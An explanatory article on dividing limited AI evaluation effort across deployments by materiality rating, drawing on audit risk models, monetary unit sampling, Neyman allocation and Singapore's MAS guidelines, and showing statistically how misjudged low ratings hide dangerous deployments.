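# Allocating AI evaluation effort by materiality when materiality is misjudged

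## What does it mean to allocate AI evaluation by materiality?

AI evaluation means testing an AI system to learn what it can do, how it fails and what harm a failure could cause. A large bank or government department may run hundreds of AI systems, and its staff can examine only some of them in depth. A common solution is to rate each use of AI by how much its failure would matter, and then test the uses where failure would matter most thoroughly. Accountants call this importance materiality, and the term has spread from financial auditing to bank supervision and then to some regulators' guidance on AI.

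Each deployment is rated for materiality, which is how much it would matter if the deployment failed. A deployment is one AI system in one use, together with its users, tools and permissions. The same language model can be part of many deployments. For example, an insurer might use it both to draft advertising copy and to settle claims. A copy editor would quickly remove an invented fact from an advertisement, but an invented fact in a claim decision could cost a claimant the money for a new roof. Materiality therefore depends on the use at least as much as on the model. Deployments with the same rating form a tier, and each tier has a default amount of testing.

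### What an evaluation takes

A full evaluation tests one deployment in depth. The evaluators first trace what data the system reads, which tools it can operate, who uses it and what happens to its output. They write test cases for ordinary use and for possible failures, and they often have to build a copy of the system's environment so that test payments don't move real money. Testers then red-team the system, which means they deliberately try to make it fail, for example by feeding it misleading documents, posing as impatient customers or hiding instructions in a web page it will read. Someone grades the results, the owner fixes the problems found, and the testers check whether the fixes work. For an AI agent with access to customer accounts, this can occupy several people for weeks.

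Such people are scarce, because they need to know how language models misbehave and also enough about lending or nursing to recognise a bad answer. Computing costs money as well. An AI system can respond differently each time it gets the same input, so one clean run proves little. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs, evaluators need about 3,000 runs, which is cheap for one-line answers but expensive for an agent that works on each task for an hour. Access is also limited, because an organisation that rents a model from a supplier usually sees its inputs and outputs but little of how the supplier trained or tested it. Suppliers also replace their models often, sometimes several times a year, so an evaluation can be partly out of date before evaluators finish writing it up.

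A screen is a shallow test that takes much less effort than a full evaluation and is used to decide which deployments get one. It might be an automated run of stock prompts, or an afternoon in which a colleague from another team tries the system out. A screen differs from a rating because it yields at least a little evidence of how the system behaves, while staff can rate a deployment from its description alone.

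### From the audit to AI

Auditors cannot check every invoice, so they look for errors large enough to change what a reader of the accounts would decide. They do not promise that the accounts are free of error. The international auditing standards define a material misstatement in roughly those terms. The US Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), holding that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would very likely consider it important in deciding how to vote. Auditors often start from a rule of thumb such as 5% of pre-tax profit and look hardest at the accounts where an error of that size could occur.

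In 1999 the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned companies and auditors against relying on the percentage rule of thumb alone, since a small misstatement may turn a loss into a profit or conceal an illegal payment. Auditors thus faced an early version of the problem with AI ratings, in which an item can fall below the threshold on the measure in use and still matter a great deal.

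Banks took up the idea for their models, the formulas and programs they use to price loans or estimate losses. In 2011 two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued joint guidance on model risk, the harm that follows when a bank acts on a wrong model or uses a sound one for the wrong purpose. They expected banks to have people independent of the developers validate each model by testing its assumptions and results, with more rigorous validation for more complex and material models.

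An auditor applies materiality to an error, whose size is an amount of money. A bank applies it to a whole model and has to estimate how much would go wrong if the model failed. The auditor's ledger also provides an upper bound, since an asset entered at $10,000 cannot be overstated by more than $10,000. The entry "internal chatbot, low impact" puts no upper bound on the harm the chatbot could cause.

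*Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), an information paper from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, describes how banks there were managing AI. Most of these banks had built on their existing rules for models. They kept an inventory of AI uses, gave each a risk materiality rating and used the rating to decide how deeply to validate and monitor it. Before launch, AI with a higher rating went to independent validators, while most banks used peer review for AI with a lower rating. Baseline standards applied to all AI, so even AI with a low rating was tested, though less thoroughly.

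### Singapore's guidelines

MAS published draft guidelines for the whole financial sector on 13 November 2025. They covered oversight, risk-management systems, controls over the life cycle of AI, and the skills and capacity that institutions need to use it, as the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners noted in *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025). In the draft, institutions that use AI as an integrated part of their business have to assess the materiality of each use along at least three dimensions, which Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*, a law firm's guide to the draft, explains as follows:

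- Impact is what a failure or malfunction would do to the institution, its customers and others with a stake in it.
- Complexity depends on the AI technology, its application and the data it uses.
- Reliance is how much autonomy the institution has granted to the AI, and how closely people oversee the process that it supports.

Of the three factors, impact is closest to materiality in the auditor's sense. Complexity has more to do with how likely a failure is and how hard it would be to foresee, since a new technique in an unfamiliar use may surprise its owner even where little is at stake. Reliance concerns whether anything would stop a wrong output from having an effect. A loan officer who reads every recommendation and often overrules them may catch a bad one before it does harm, but an officer who approves three hundred a day is much less of a safeguard. The rating therefore combines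 the size of a possible harm with its likelihood, and two people who agree on the facts may still weigh the factors differently.

The draft also had institutions assess materiality twice, according to another law firm's summary, Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*. Inherent materiality is the risk before any controls, and residual materiality is the risk that remains after them. Under the draft, testing should then be proportionate to the assessed materiality. Inherent materiality seems the safer basis for deciding how much to test. Suppose a bank lowers a deployment's rating from high to low because a filter blocks dangerous requests, and then tests it lightly because of the low rating. The bank has then relied on the filter before finding out whether it works.

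MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026, and they take effect a year later for all financial institutions and all forms of AI (Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, 2026). *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (Xinhua, 2026) lists risk-proportionate application among the key expectations, so MAS kept the principle after the consultation. The guidelines are not law, but Hogan Lovells, writing about the draft, thought MAS was increasingly likely to examine AI governance in its routine inspections. Tan also reports that MAS intends to consult again in 2027 on what further guidance AI agents need.

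Expectations on oversight and risk-management systems apply from October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls from October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The draft placed the rating of AI uses under risk-management systems, and evaluation and testing under life-cycle controls. If that arrangement holds, institutions must rate their AI uses a year before they must match their testing to the ratings. They could use that year to check how accurate the ratings are.

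Other regulators also sort AI by risk. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets risk classes in law. Singapore is a clearer example of allocating evaluation by materiality because MAS has each institution rate its own AI and ties the depth of testing directly to that rating.

### Assessed and true materiality

A deployment's assessed rating is the materiality rating it was given. Its true materiality is the rating it would get if all the facts were known. Nobody observes the true rating directly. The closest approximation is a new rating made after a full evaluation or a serious incident, when far more of the facts are known.

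A tool's materiality rating can be wrong from the start if its owner describes it as a summariser of internal notes and does not mention that it can also send email. The rating can also become wrong later, when staff start using the summaries to decide which complaints to answer. MAS found that most banks had processes for checking whether ratings remained appropriate. These checks help with later changes if somebody tells the reviewers about the new use. A review that relies on the owner's original description will probably produce the original rating.

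Some deployments never get a rating. MAS observed that even widely accepted definitions leave considerable ambiguity about what counts as AI, and that a few banks still kept their inventories in spreadsheets, which go out of date more easily. According to Baker McKenzie's outline, the draft guidelines also let an institution have only basic policies if AI is not an integrated part of its business processes. Deciding whether it is integrated is a single judgement of materiality for the whole institution, and an institution that gets it wrong may never examine its individual uses of AI.

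### Two errors, one of them quiet

A materiality rating can be too high or too low. If an organisation rates a deployment too high, it wastes effort. Evaluators might spend weeks on a harmless translation tool, delaying its launch and leaving another deployment without the test it needs. If the organisation puts a highly material deployment in a low tier, nobody looks for the danger it poses.

Over-rating a tool's materiality tends to get noticed. Evaluators find that little could go wrong and can recommend a lower rating for the next year. The tool's owner also has reason to complain about the paperwork, and the complaint can be reasonable, since capacity spent evaluating a harmless tool is unavailable for other tools. Firms that own the tools can also comment when a regulator writes its rules. For example, ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for the securities industry in Asia, sent MAS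 a response to the Singapore draft. But customers whom an under-rated tool might harm often do not know that it exists.

More basically, under-rating is hard to detect because the evidence that would correct it comes from testing. The number of dangers an organisation finds in a tier depends on how many exist, what share of the deployments it tests, and how often its tests catch a danger that is present. If it tests almost none of the deployments in the low tier, it will find almost no dangers there, however many exist. A manager who compares findings across tiers may well take this as proof that the ratings are right.

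A clean record is weak evidence of safety when any testing was unlikely to reveal a danger. Suppose, for illustration, that a low-rated deployment has a 5% chance of being dangerous and that harmless deployments always pass their tests. If a full evaluation that would detect the danger 80% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. If a screen that would detect it 10% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 4.5%. If nobody tests the deployment, the absence of findings leaves the chance at 5%.

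Experience in use is another source of evidence, and an untested deployment that runs for years without trouble deserves some credit. How much depends on whether anyone would notice trouble. The banks that MAS reviewed matched the depth of both validation and monitoring to materiality, so a low rating reduces testing before launch and also the monitoring that could reveal trouble afterwards. A trouble-free record is least informative about rare disasters. A deployment with a 2% chance each year of causing a very large loss has a better than four in five chance of getting through a decade without one. Tail exposure is the part of total expected harm that comes from such rare, very large losses, and an organisation can carry a good deal of it through many uneventful years.

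An organisation that wants evidence from its low tier must plan for it in advance. It can set a floor, which is a minimum share of testing reserved for low-tier deployments. It can also set triggers, which are conditions that move a deployment to closer testing, such as a new permission or a sudden rise in the number of users. Some evaluators work in steps, starting with a quick test and investigating further only if it reveals a possible problem. When new evidence shows that a rating is wrong, the remedy is re-tiering, which moves the deployment, or a whole class of similar deployments, to another tier. Each of these measures takes capacity away from deployments that already look dangerous, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how often low ratings are wrong and how much harm is missed when they are.

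The example fleet is an illustrative set of 500 AI deployments run by an invented organisation, whose risk staff have rated 20 of them high, 80 medium and 400 low. The high tier includes a system that decides on loans and another that freezes accounts on suspicion of fraud. The medium tier contains tools that draft replies to customers for a person to check. The low tier contains meeting summarisers, translation aids, search tools for internal policies and many small assistants that individual teams set up for themselves. The organisation has the people and money for 60 full evaluations a year. Its risk staff do not know how many of the 400 low-rated deployments should be rated higher.

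## How would a fixed budget be divided if the ratings were right?

Even if all 500 ratings in the example fleet are correct, the organisation has to divide its 60 full evaluations among the three tiers. If it tested the same share of each tier, 48 evaluations would go to low-rated deployments and only two to high-rated ones, although the high tier contains the systems that decide on loans and freeze accounts. Auditors and survey statisticians faced this problem long before AI and have three standard methods for it. The audit risk model sets how thoroughly to test, monetary unit sampling picks individual items by their value, and Neyman allocation divides a sample among groups.

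### The audit risk model

An auditor can approve accounts that contain a material error only if three things go wrong. The error has to arise, the organisation's own controls have to miss it, and the auditor has to miss it too. The audit risk model multiplies the three probabilities:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises if there are no controls. Control risk is the chance that the controls fail to prevent or correct it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests then fail to find it. The auditor has to take the first two as given but can lower detection risk by testing more. The usual procedure is to fix an acceptable audit risk, often 5%, and solve for detection risk:

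detection risk = audit risk ÷ (inherent risk × control risk)

The European Commission's *Guidance on sampling methods for audit authorities* (2017), written for the bodies that audit spending from EU funds, gives two worked cases, both with an inherent risk of 100%. If controls are weak and control risk is 50%, detection risk must be 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 10%, so the tests need a 90% chance of catching a material error. If controls are good and control risk is 12.5%, detection risk can rise to 40%, and the auditor can use a smaller sample. *AS 1101*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of US companies, likewise calls for a lower detection risk, and therefore more evidence, when the risk of misstatement is higher.

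The European Court of Auditors' *Assurance model* converts these percentages into minimum sample sizes, from 30 items where inherent risk is not high and controls are excellent to 150 where inherent risk is high and controls are poor or untested. If 2% of the items are wrong, a random sample of *n* items contains none of them with probability 0.98ⁿ. This probability is about 55% for 30 items and 5% for 150, which match the detection risks the court allows in the two cases.

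For an AI deployment, inherent risk would be the chance of a serious fault, control risk the chance that a filter or human reviewer fails to stop the harm, and detection risk the chance that evaluators miss the fault. Suppose the risk staff put a policy search tool's inherent risk at 20% and its control risk at 25%. The product of the two is already 5%, so detection risk can be 100% and no testing is needed under the model. A table of examples in the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, marks such cases as ones where the auditor may not need the planned sample. The European Court of Auditors, however, always requires some testing, partly because managers can override controls and staff can collude to evade them.

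Neither the PCAOB nor the European Commission treats the formula as exact. The Commission concedes that auditors may find it hard to quantify inherent and control risk and tend to use words such as "low" and "high". A bigger drawback for the example fleet is that the model calculates how much work a target requires, not how to divide a fixed budget. If the targets for all 500 deployments required 90 evaluations in total, the organisation would know that its budget of 60 was too small, but not which 30 evaluations to drop. Auditors at the European Court of Auditors who can't do all the work must find other evidence or narrow their conclusion.

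### Monetary unit sampling

In the late 1950s Kenneth Stringer, of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, began looking for a way to use statistical sampling in audits. Most items in an account are free of error, according to the National Academies' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, so an ordinary sample may contain no errors. The usual formula then gives a margin of error of zero, which is absurd. Stringer and the Princeton statistician Frederick Stephan developed a procedure that avoids this problem, and it is apparently the origin of monetary unit sampling.

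The auditor samples individual euros or dollars and then checks the invoice each one belongs to. If a ledger totals €1 million and the auditor wants 50 items, the sampling interval is €1 million ÷ 50, or €20,000. The auditor lists the invoices with a running total, picks a random starting point within the first €20,000, and takes every 20,000th euro from there. A €2,000 invoice has a 10% chance of selection, and a €10,000 invoice has a 50% chance. A €30,000 invoice is certain to be selected because it is larger than the interval. *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing* (Berger, Chiodini and Zenga, 2020) expresses an item's chance of selection as *n*, the sample size, times the item's recorded value divided by the total recorded value, with a maximum of 1.

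Items that are certain to be selected form a take-all stratum, a group that the auditor examines completely. The European Commission gives an example with 3,852 projects, spending of about €4.2 billion and a planned sample of 77. The sampling interval is the total spending divided by 77, or about €54.5 million. Eight projects exceed it, and they make up 0.2% of the projects but 19% of the spending. The auditor examines all eight, removes them from the list and calculates a new interval of about €49.5 million for the other 69 selections. If any remaining project exceeds the new interval, it joins the take-all group and the auditor calculates the interval again.

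Auditors like the method because it directs their work towards the items that could be overstated the most (Horgan 1998, *A Comparison of Lahiri and Sieve Sampling with Traditional MUS Methods*). Some evidence supports using size as a guide to where errors are. In a group of accounts-receivable audits that the National Academies review, the median error rate was 2.4% when researchers counted items and 4.0% when they counted dollars, because larger items were more likely to contain an error. However, the average amount of error did not seem to rise with an item's size. The researchers had also chosen accounts with many errors, so typical accounts may differ.

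An item recorded at zero can never be selected, so the auditor has to examine such items separately. Stringer's upper limit on the total error assumes that no item is overstated by more than its recorded value. Items missing from the ledger can't be selected either, and the PCAOB advises auditors looking for omissions to sample from another source, such as shipping documents. An AI inventory has the same gap when staff have never registered a tool.

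### Neyman allocation

Survey statisticians often divide a population into groups, or strata, and sample each one separately. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule for how large each sample should be. Le Gleut, in *Stratification and Computation of Allocations in Business Surveys*, a note from the French statistics office INSEE, gives it as

*n*ₕ = *n* × *N*ₕ*S*ₕ ÷ (sum of *N*ⱼ*S*ⱼ over all strata)

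Here *n* is the total sample size, *n*ₕ is the sample size in stratum *h*, *N*ₕ is the number of members in the stratum and *S*ₕ is their standard deviation, which measures how much they differ from one another. A stratum gets a larger sample if it has more members or if its members vary more.

The formula does not depend on the average loss in a stratum. If all 400 low-tier deployments caused the same loss, one evaluation would be enough to calculate the tier's total, however large that loss was. When losses differ, an extra evaluation in a stratum lowers the variance of the estimated total by roughly *N*ₕ²*S*ₕ² ÷ *n*ₕ², so the gain shrinks as *n*ₕ grows. The budget is best divided when moving an evaluation from one stratum to another would not lower the variance any further, which happens when *n*ₕ is proportional to *N*ₕ*S*ₕ.

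Suppose that the standard deviations of loss in the example fleet are 50 in the high tier, 5 in the medium tier and 0.5 in the low tier, in any unit of money, and that a full evaluation reveals a deployment's expected loss and costs the same in every tier. The products *N*ₕ*S*ₕ are then 1,000, 400 and 200, totalling 1,600. The high tier's share of 60 evaluations is 60 × 1,000 ÷ 1,600, or 37.5, but the tier has only 20 deployments. Le Gleut gives the standard remedy, which is to take the whole stratum and recalculate the allocation for the others. The organisation therefore evaluates all 20 high-rated deployments and divides the other 40 evaluations between medium and low in the ratio 400 to 200.

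| Tier | Deployments | Standard deviation of loss | Product | First pass | Final allocation | Share of tier evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 37.5 | 20 | 100% |
| Medium | 80 | 5 | 400 | 15 | 27 | 34% |
| Low | 400 | 0.5 | 200 | 7.5 | 13 | 3% |

This allocation of 20, 27 and 13 is much more precise than testing the same fraction of each tier. On the assumed figures, the standard error of the estimated total loss (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 83. Testing the same fraction of each tier would raise it to about 680, almost all of it from the 18 high-rated deployments left unevaluated. Large take-all groups are common in practice. According to Le Gleut, they often make up half the sample in French business surveys, where the biggest companies account for much of the turnover.

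Monetary unit sampling gives the same allocation if each deployment has a "recorded value" of 50, 5 or 0.5 according to its tier. The 20 high-rated deployments each have a value above the sampling interval, so they are certain to be selected. The remaining value is 600, so the interval for the other 40 selections is 15. A medium deployment then has a one in three chance of selection and a low one has a one in thirty chance, which gives about 27 medium and 13 low deployments. The two methods give the same allocation whenever the standard deviation in each stratum is the same multiple of that stratum's average size.

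Evaluations rarely cost the same in every tier. A meeting summariser has few tools to trace and needs no copy of a payment system, so testers might finish evaluating it in days. When the total cost is fixed instead of the number of items, Le Gleut's solution is to make *n*ₕ proportional to *N*ₕ*S*ₕ ÷ √*C*ₕ, where *C*ₕ is the cost of one evaluation in the stratum. The square root appears because the best division equalises what one more evaluation adds per unit of cost across strata, and what it adds is inversely proportional to the square of the number already done.

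Suppose a low-tier evaluation costs a quarter as much as any other. The high tier is still a take-all group, which leaves enough money for 40 evaluations at the normal price. The medium tier's figure is still 400, while the low tier's rises from 200 to 200 ÷ √0.25, also 400. The two tiers therefore get equal numbers of evaluations, and the money pays for 32 in each. The lower cost more than doubles the number of low-tier evaluations, with the ratings unchanged.

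### Estimating the total or finding the worst

Neyman's rule gives the most precise estimate of the fleet's total loss, but the organisation may care more about finding dangerous deployments so that it can fix them. If the ratings are right and every medium deployment is more likely than any low one to have a serious fault, the best way to find them is to evaluate all 20 high-rated deployments, 40 medium ones and no low ones. The 13 low-tier evaluations in the base allocation are there to estimate that tier's share of the total loss.

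The US Internal Revenue Service tries to recover unpaid tax and also has to estimate how much goes unpaid across the country. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, measured how far these two goals conflict. They treated the agency's random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a complete population and simulated several ways to choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. Every return in the data had already been closely audited, so they could compare each estimate with the true figure.

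Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment found $43.6 million, but the resulting estimates of average underpayment were off by 16.4% on average. Random selection found $12.7 million, and its estimates averaged within 1.5% of the true figure. The researchers also designed a mixed method that selects at random but gives returns with higher predicted underpayment a better chance of selection, much as monetary unit sampling favors items with higher recorded values. It found $41.5 million, and its estimates averaged within 0.4% of the true figure.

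On average, the mixed method seems to achieve both goals with almost no sacrifice, but its estimates varied widely between runs. The 0.4% is an average over 20 simulated runs in which overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The standard deviation between runs was 31%, compared with about 15% for random selection and 9% for always choosing the highest predictions. An agency that used the mixed method once could therefore get an estimate that was far off. The more an auditor concentrates on the likely offenders, the fewer returns remain to represent everyone else, so each of those returns has to represent a large number of taxpayers.

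INSEE has a simpler compromise for surveys with two aims. It calculates the best allocation for each aim and averages the two. For the example fleet, averaging 20 high, 27 medium and 13 low with 20 high, 40 medium and 0 low gives 20 high, 33 or 34 medium and 6 or 7 low. Le Gleut notes that equal weights are open to question. The right weights depend on how the organisation would use each kind of result, for instance whether its board would change the AI budget if it knew the total risk.

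### Choosing test cases adaptively

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same ideas within a single evaluation, to choose which test questions to put to a language model when experts can grade only some of the answers. A second, often smaller model predicts where the tested model will do badly. The method picks those questions more often and gives them less weight in the final score to correct for the uneven selection. On text-classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, this typically cut the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random selection, with a median of 32%.

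The method did poorly on film reviews when the same large model served as both the guide and the model under test. Of the 45 reviews on which the tested model seemed to do worst, about three quarters had the wrong answer in the answer key, so the method had been using its budget on clerical errors. It worked again once the researchers removed the most suspicious reviews.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, tried to extend the approach to models that write out their answers in full. When they adapted the 2025 method, it did no better than random selection. They attribute this to the correcting weights. If a question is easy for the guiding model but the tested model gets it wrong, the question is unlikely to be sampled, but if it is, its huge weight can make it dominate the result.

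Their own method uses Neyman allocation. The guiding model answers every question ten times, and the researchers sort the questions into five groups by how much the ten answers differ in meaning. They use the disagreement in each group as a stand-in for its standard deviation, divide the grading budget accordingly, and choose questions at random within each group. On a set of 3,000 exam questions, 144 graded answers gave the same precision as 200 chosen at random. Across four test sets, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer graded answers, with an average of 22.9%.

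These savings are useful but modest. A saving of 22.9% would stretch 60 evaluations to about 78 if grading were the only cost, but evaluators also have to build test environments and red-team the system, and the method doesn't reduce that work. Liu and colleagues also used only questions with a definite right answer, whereas many failures that matter in a deployment, such as a misleading reply to a distressed customer, are matters of judgement.

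Liu and colleagues were also cautious about trusting their stand-in. They added a constant of 0.75 to an estimated standard deviation that cannot exceed 0.5, so before rounding no group's sampling rate can be more than about 1.7 times another's. In the example fleet, the medium tier's rate is ten times the low tier's. That steeper allocation makes sense only if the organisation trusts its standard deviations much more than Liu and colleagues trusted theirs.

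### What someone has to know beforehand

For all these methods, someone must supply figures before testing starts. The audit risk model needs inherent and control risk, monetary unit sampling needs a recorded value for every item, and Neyman allocation needs a standard deviation for every stratum. Liu and colleagues point out that the true standard deviations are unavailable until someone has graded every answer, which would make sampling unnecessary.

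Auditors and statisticians have reasonable ways to estimate variation before they divide a sample. A ledger already contains the recorded values. INSEE takes its standard deviations from earlier rounds of the same survey or, for a new topic, uses something it knows about every company, such as turnover. The European Commission tells auditors to use past results or a pilot sample, and one of its examples has a pilot of 20 items in each sampled stratum. In the example fleet, pilots of 20 evaluations each in the medium and low tiers would use up all 40 evaluations left after the high tier, so none would remain to divide using the results.

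The PCAOB expects auditors to revise their risk assessments if a sample contains more errors than those assessments implied. This works only if the sample is large enough to reveal those errors. The organisation in the example has no earlier survey and no ledger. Its figure of 0.5 for the low tier comes from the same judgement that rated those 400 deployments low, and if even a few of them are dangerous, the true figure could be many times larger.

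## What happens to the arithmetic when a low rating is wrong?

Monetary unit sampling leads auditors to the largest recorded amounts. It works well for finding amounts recorded too large, but it is likely to miss amounts recorded too small because the error itself lowers their chance of selection. Suppose the sampling interval is €20,000 and a clerk has entered a €200,000 invoice as €200. The invoice now has a 1% chance of being selected, when its correct value would have made selection certain.

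If the auditor does draw the invoice, the projected error will be far too large. Auditors project an error by expressing it as a proportion of the recorded value and applying that proportion to the whole interval. This invoice is too low by 999 times its recorded value, so the projected understatement is 999 × €20,000, or €19.98 million, in a ledger of €1 million. The true understatement is €199,800. The projection is right on average, because the auditor has a 1% chance of drawing the invoice and 1% of €19.98 million is €199,800, but in any single audit it is either zero or 100 times the true amount.

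The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), written for audits of federal agencies, therefore recommends the method mainly for overstatement, and only where no item can be wrong by more than its selected amount. Auditors who expect larger understatements should generally use classical variables sampling, in which every item in a stratum has the same chance of selection. They can also sample a related list. For example, to find debts recorded too low, they sample payments made after the year end and trace each one back to the accounts. A large payment has a good chance of selection even if the ledger shows a small debt. An organisation with many AI systems could similarly sample emails sent or account changes made and trace each one to the deployment responsible. A system labelled a summariser that sends thousands of emails a week would probably appear in the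 sample, whatever its rating.

The National Academies review audits in which errors in accounts receivable were mostly overstatements, while errors in accounts payable and purchases tended to be understatements. Lakis and Masiulevičius (2017), in *Limitations and Application Possibilities of the Monetory Unit Audit Sampling Method*, advise against using monetary unit sampling for liabilities, where there is a high risk that something is missing from the books. A materiality rating is more like a liability than an asset, because a low rating usually means less paperwork for the deployment's owner, who therefore has a reason to understate it.

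### Companies in the wrong stratum

Survey statisticians have the same problem with stratum jumpers, businesses that a survey's list puts in the wrong stratum. The monthly US jobs survey, for example, sorts employers by state, industry and eight size classes, and weights each sampled employer by the inverse of its chance of selection, according to the blog post *Survey Statistics* (2025). An employer with a one in a hundred chance of selection therefore represents a hundred employers. If the list shows five employees but the employer has 5,000, it adds 500,000 jobs to a simple weighted total.

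Hidiroglou and Srinath (1991) point out in *Problems Associated with Designing Sub-Annual Business Surveys* that some businesses are in the wrong stratum from the start and others change later. *Impact of Stratum Composition Changes on the Accuracy of the Estimates* (Krapavickaitė, 2022) examines the bias and variance that arise when companies join, split or change stratum between sample selection and data collection. Statisticians notice such changes more often among sampled businesses, so if they correct the list only where they notice an error, the sampled part becomes more accurate than the rest.

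A survey planner can allow in advance for jumpers, units whose true size differs greatly from their listed size. Rivest (2002), in *A generalization of the Lavallée and Hidiroglou algorithm for stratification*, offers two models of the gap between the two sizes. In the first, true size varies around listed size for every unit, while in the second, the two agree for most units and differ greatly for a few. Rivest builds each model into an algorithm that chooses the stratum boundaries and sample sizes together. A fleet with a few badly under-rated deployments fits the second model. The planner has to guess the share of jumpers before sampling, and any guess above zero raises the variation assumed for the low strata, which increases their share of the sample.

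Mulrow and Jones, in *Sampling Administrative Records*, counted the corporate tax returns that the US Internal Revenue Service had put in the wrong stratum. For its 1985 statistics, the agency divided about 3.5 million returns into ten strata by assets and income. It sampled every return in the top stratum and 0.35% of those in the bottom one. When staff examined the sampled returns in detail, they found 3,449 in the wrong stratum, about 4% of the sample. Nearly three quarters of the mistakes were extra digits in the asset figure, usually because someone had entered dollars and cents where the form needed only dollars.

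Extra digits make a small company look large. Of the 22,197 returns in the top stratum, 2,106 belonged lower down. These mistakes barely affected the statistics, because the agency examined the whole stratum and each return represented only itself. In the bottom stratum, staff found 28 misplaced returns among 4,955. But each represented 286 companies, so the 28 implied about 8,000 misplaced companies, nearly all outside the sample. Some may have belonged only one stratum higher, but Mulrow and Jones still conclude that the real problem is companies misplaced into the low strata.

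In *An Investigation of Stratification Errors*, Mulrow and Woodburn used a simulation to compare three ways of handling a return found in the wrong stratum. They built a miniature population of about 25,000 companies, misplaced 1%, 3% or 5% of them by adding or dropping two digits, and drew 100 samples. The first method corrected a company's figures but left it in its original stratum with its original weight. The second moved the company to the right stratum and changed the population counts by one. The third also moved the company's share of the unsampled companies, so a company representing 286 took 286 with it.

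Leaving the weight alone worked best on average. With 3% of companies misplaced, the estimate of total assets was within 0.03% of the true figure. Moving the company and its share gave an estimate 0.7% too high. Moving only the company gave an estimate 3.9% too high overall, with errors of almost 80% in the upper strata. But these are averages over many samples, and an organisation that evaluates its AI once a year gets only one. Mulrow and Woodburn had not yet measured how much the estimates varied between samples.

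### Eight wrong ratings out of 400

Suppose 8 of the 400 low-rated deployments in the example fleet are truly high. If a truly high deployment has an expected loss of 100 and a truly low one has an expected loss of 1, in the same units as before, the low tier's true expected loss is 392 + 800, or 1,192. The eight misrated deployments account for about two thirds of that.

Neyman allocation gave this tier 13 evaluations when the ratings were right. If staff choose the 13 at random, the chance that they miss all eight is

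(392 ÷ 400) × (391 ÷ 399) × … × (380 ÷ 388) ≈ 77%

That leaves a 23% chance of finding at least one, provided every evaluation reveals a deployment's true loss.

If the 13 evaluations include none of the eight misrated deployments, the estimated total for the tier is 400, about a third of the true total of 1,192. If they include one, its result is counted as 400 ÷ 13, or about 31, deployments. That adds about 3,080 to the estimate, although all eight together add only 800 to the true total. The estimate is then about 3,450, nearly three times the true total. The average estimate over all possible samples equals the true total, but no single sample gives an estimate near it.

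Estimates for a subgroup can be even more fragile. Suppose the organisation wants the average loss of its truly high deployments. It has evaluated all 20 in the high tier, each with a weight of 1, and one of the hidden eight, with a weight of 31. That single deployment has about 60% of the total weight. Xu, Landsman and Graubard (2021), in *Estimation of Domain Means from Business Surveys*, describe the same effect in business surveys, where jumpers can cause extreme variation in the weights and skewed estimates, especially in subgroups with few observations.

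The organisation chose 13 evaluations because it assumed a standard deviation of 0.5 in the low tier. With eight truly high deployments in the tier, the gap between the two kinds of deployment contributes 0.02 × 0.98 × 99², or about 192, to the variance. Variation within each kind adds 0.02 × 50² + 0.98 × 0.5², or about 50, if the eight vary as much as the deployments in the high tier. The total variance is about 242, which gives a standard deviation of 15.6. The standard error of the fleet's estimated total is about 1,700, but the organisation believes it is 83.

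With the true standard deviation, the low tier's product in Neyman's formula is 400 × 15.6, or about 6,230, while the medium tier's is still 400. The low tier should therefore get 38 of the 40 evaluations left after the high tier. Even one hidden deployment would shift most of those 40 to the low tier.

| Truly high deployments among the 400 | Standard deviation of the low tier | Low tier's share of 40 evaluations | Chance that 13 random tests find one |
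|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 13 | none |
| 1 | 5.6 | 34 | 3% |
| 4 | 11.1 | 37 | 12% |
| 8 | 15.6 | 38 | 23% |

So the best allocation depends mainly on whether the low tier contains any such deployments, and much less on how many. Thirteen random tests are a poor way to find out whether there are any.

If the formula allocated all 60 evaluations, the high tier would get 8, the medium tier 3 and the low tier 49. An organisation would struggle to justify leaving untested 12 deployments that it knows are high-materiality in order to get a more precise total.

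### What a clean result proves

The most likely outcome of the 13 evaluations is that they find nothing. If a share *p* of a large tier is dangerous, *n* random tests all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest share that is still consistent with a clean result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 13 tests without errors, the National Academies' binomial bound is 0.206, or about one in five. If about 80 of the 400 deployments were dangerous, 13 random tests would miss them all one time in twenty. The risk staff may have good reasons to think the number is far smaller, but those reasons would have to come from somewhere other than the 13 tests.

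The usual margin of error hides this because it is close to zero when a sample contains no errors. The National Academies cite calculations by Frost and Tamura in which 2% of items contained an error, the same share as in the low tier. With a sample of 50, the true total was above the upper limit of a 95% interval 48% of the time, instead of the expected 2.5%. Even with a sample of 800, this happened about 10% of the time.

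The organisation would need 124 random evaluations in the low tier to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the eight. That is fewer than the about 150 needed for a very large population, because ruling out each harmless deployment leaves a smaller group to search. At 60 full evaluations a year, 124 would take more than two years and leave none for the other tiers.

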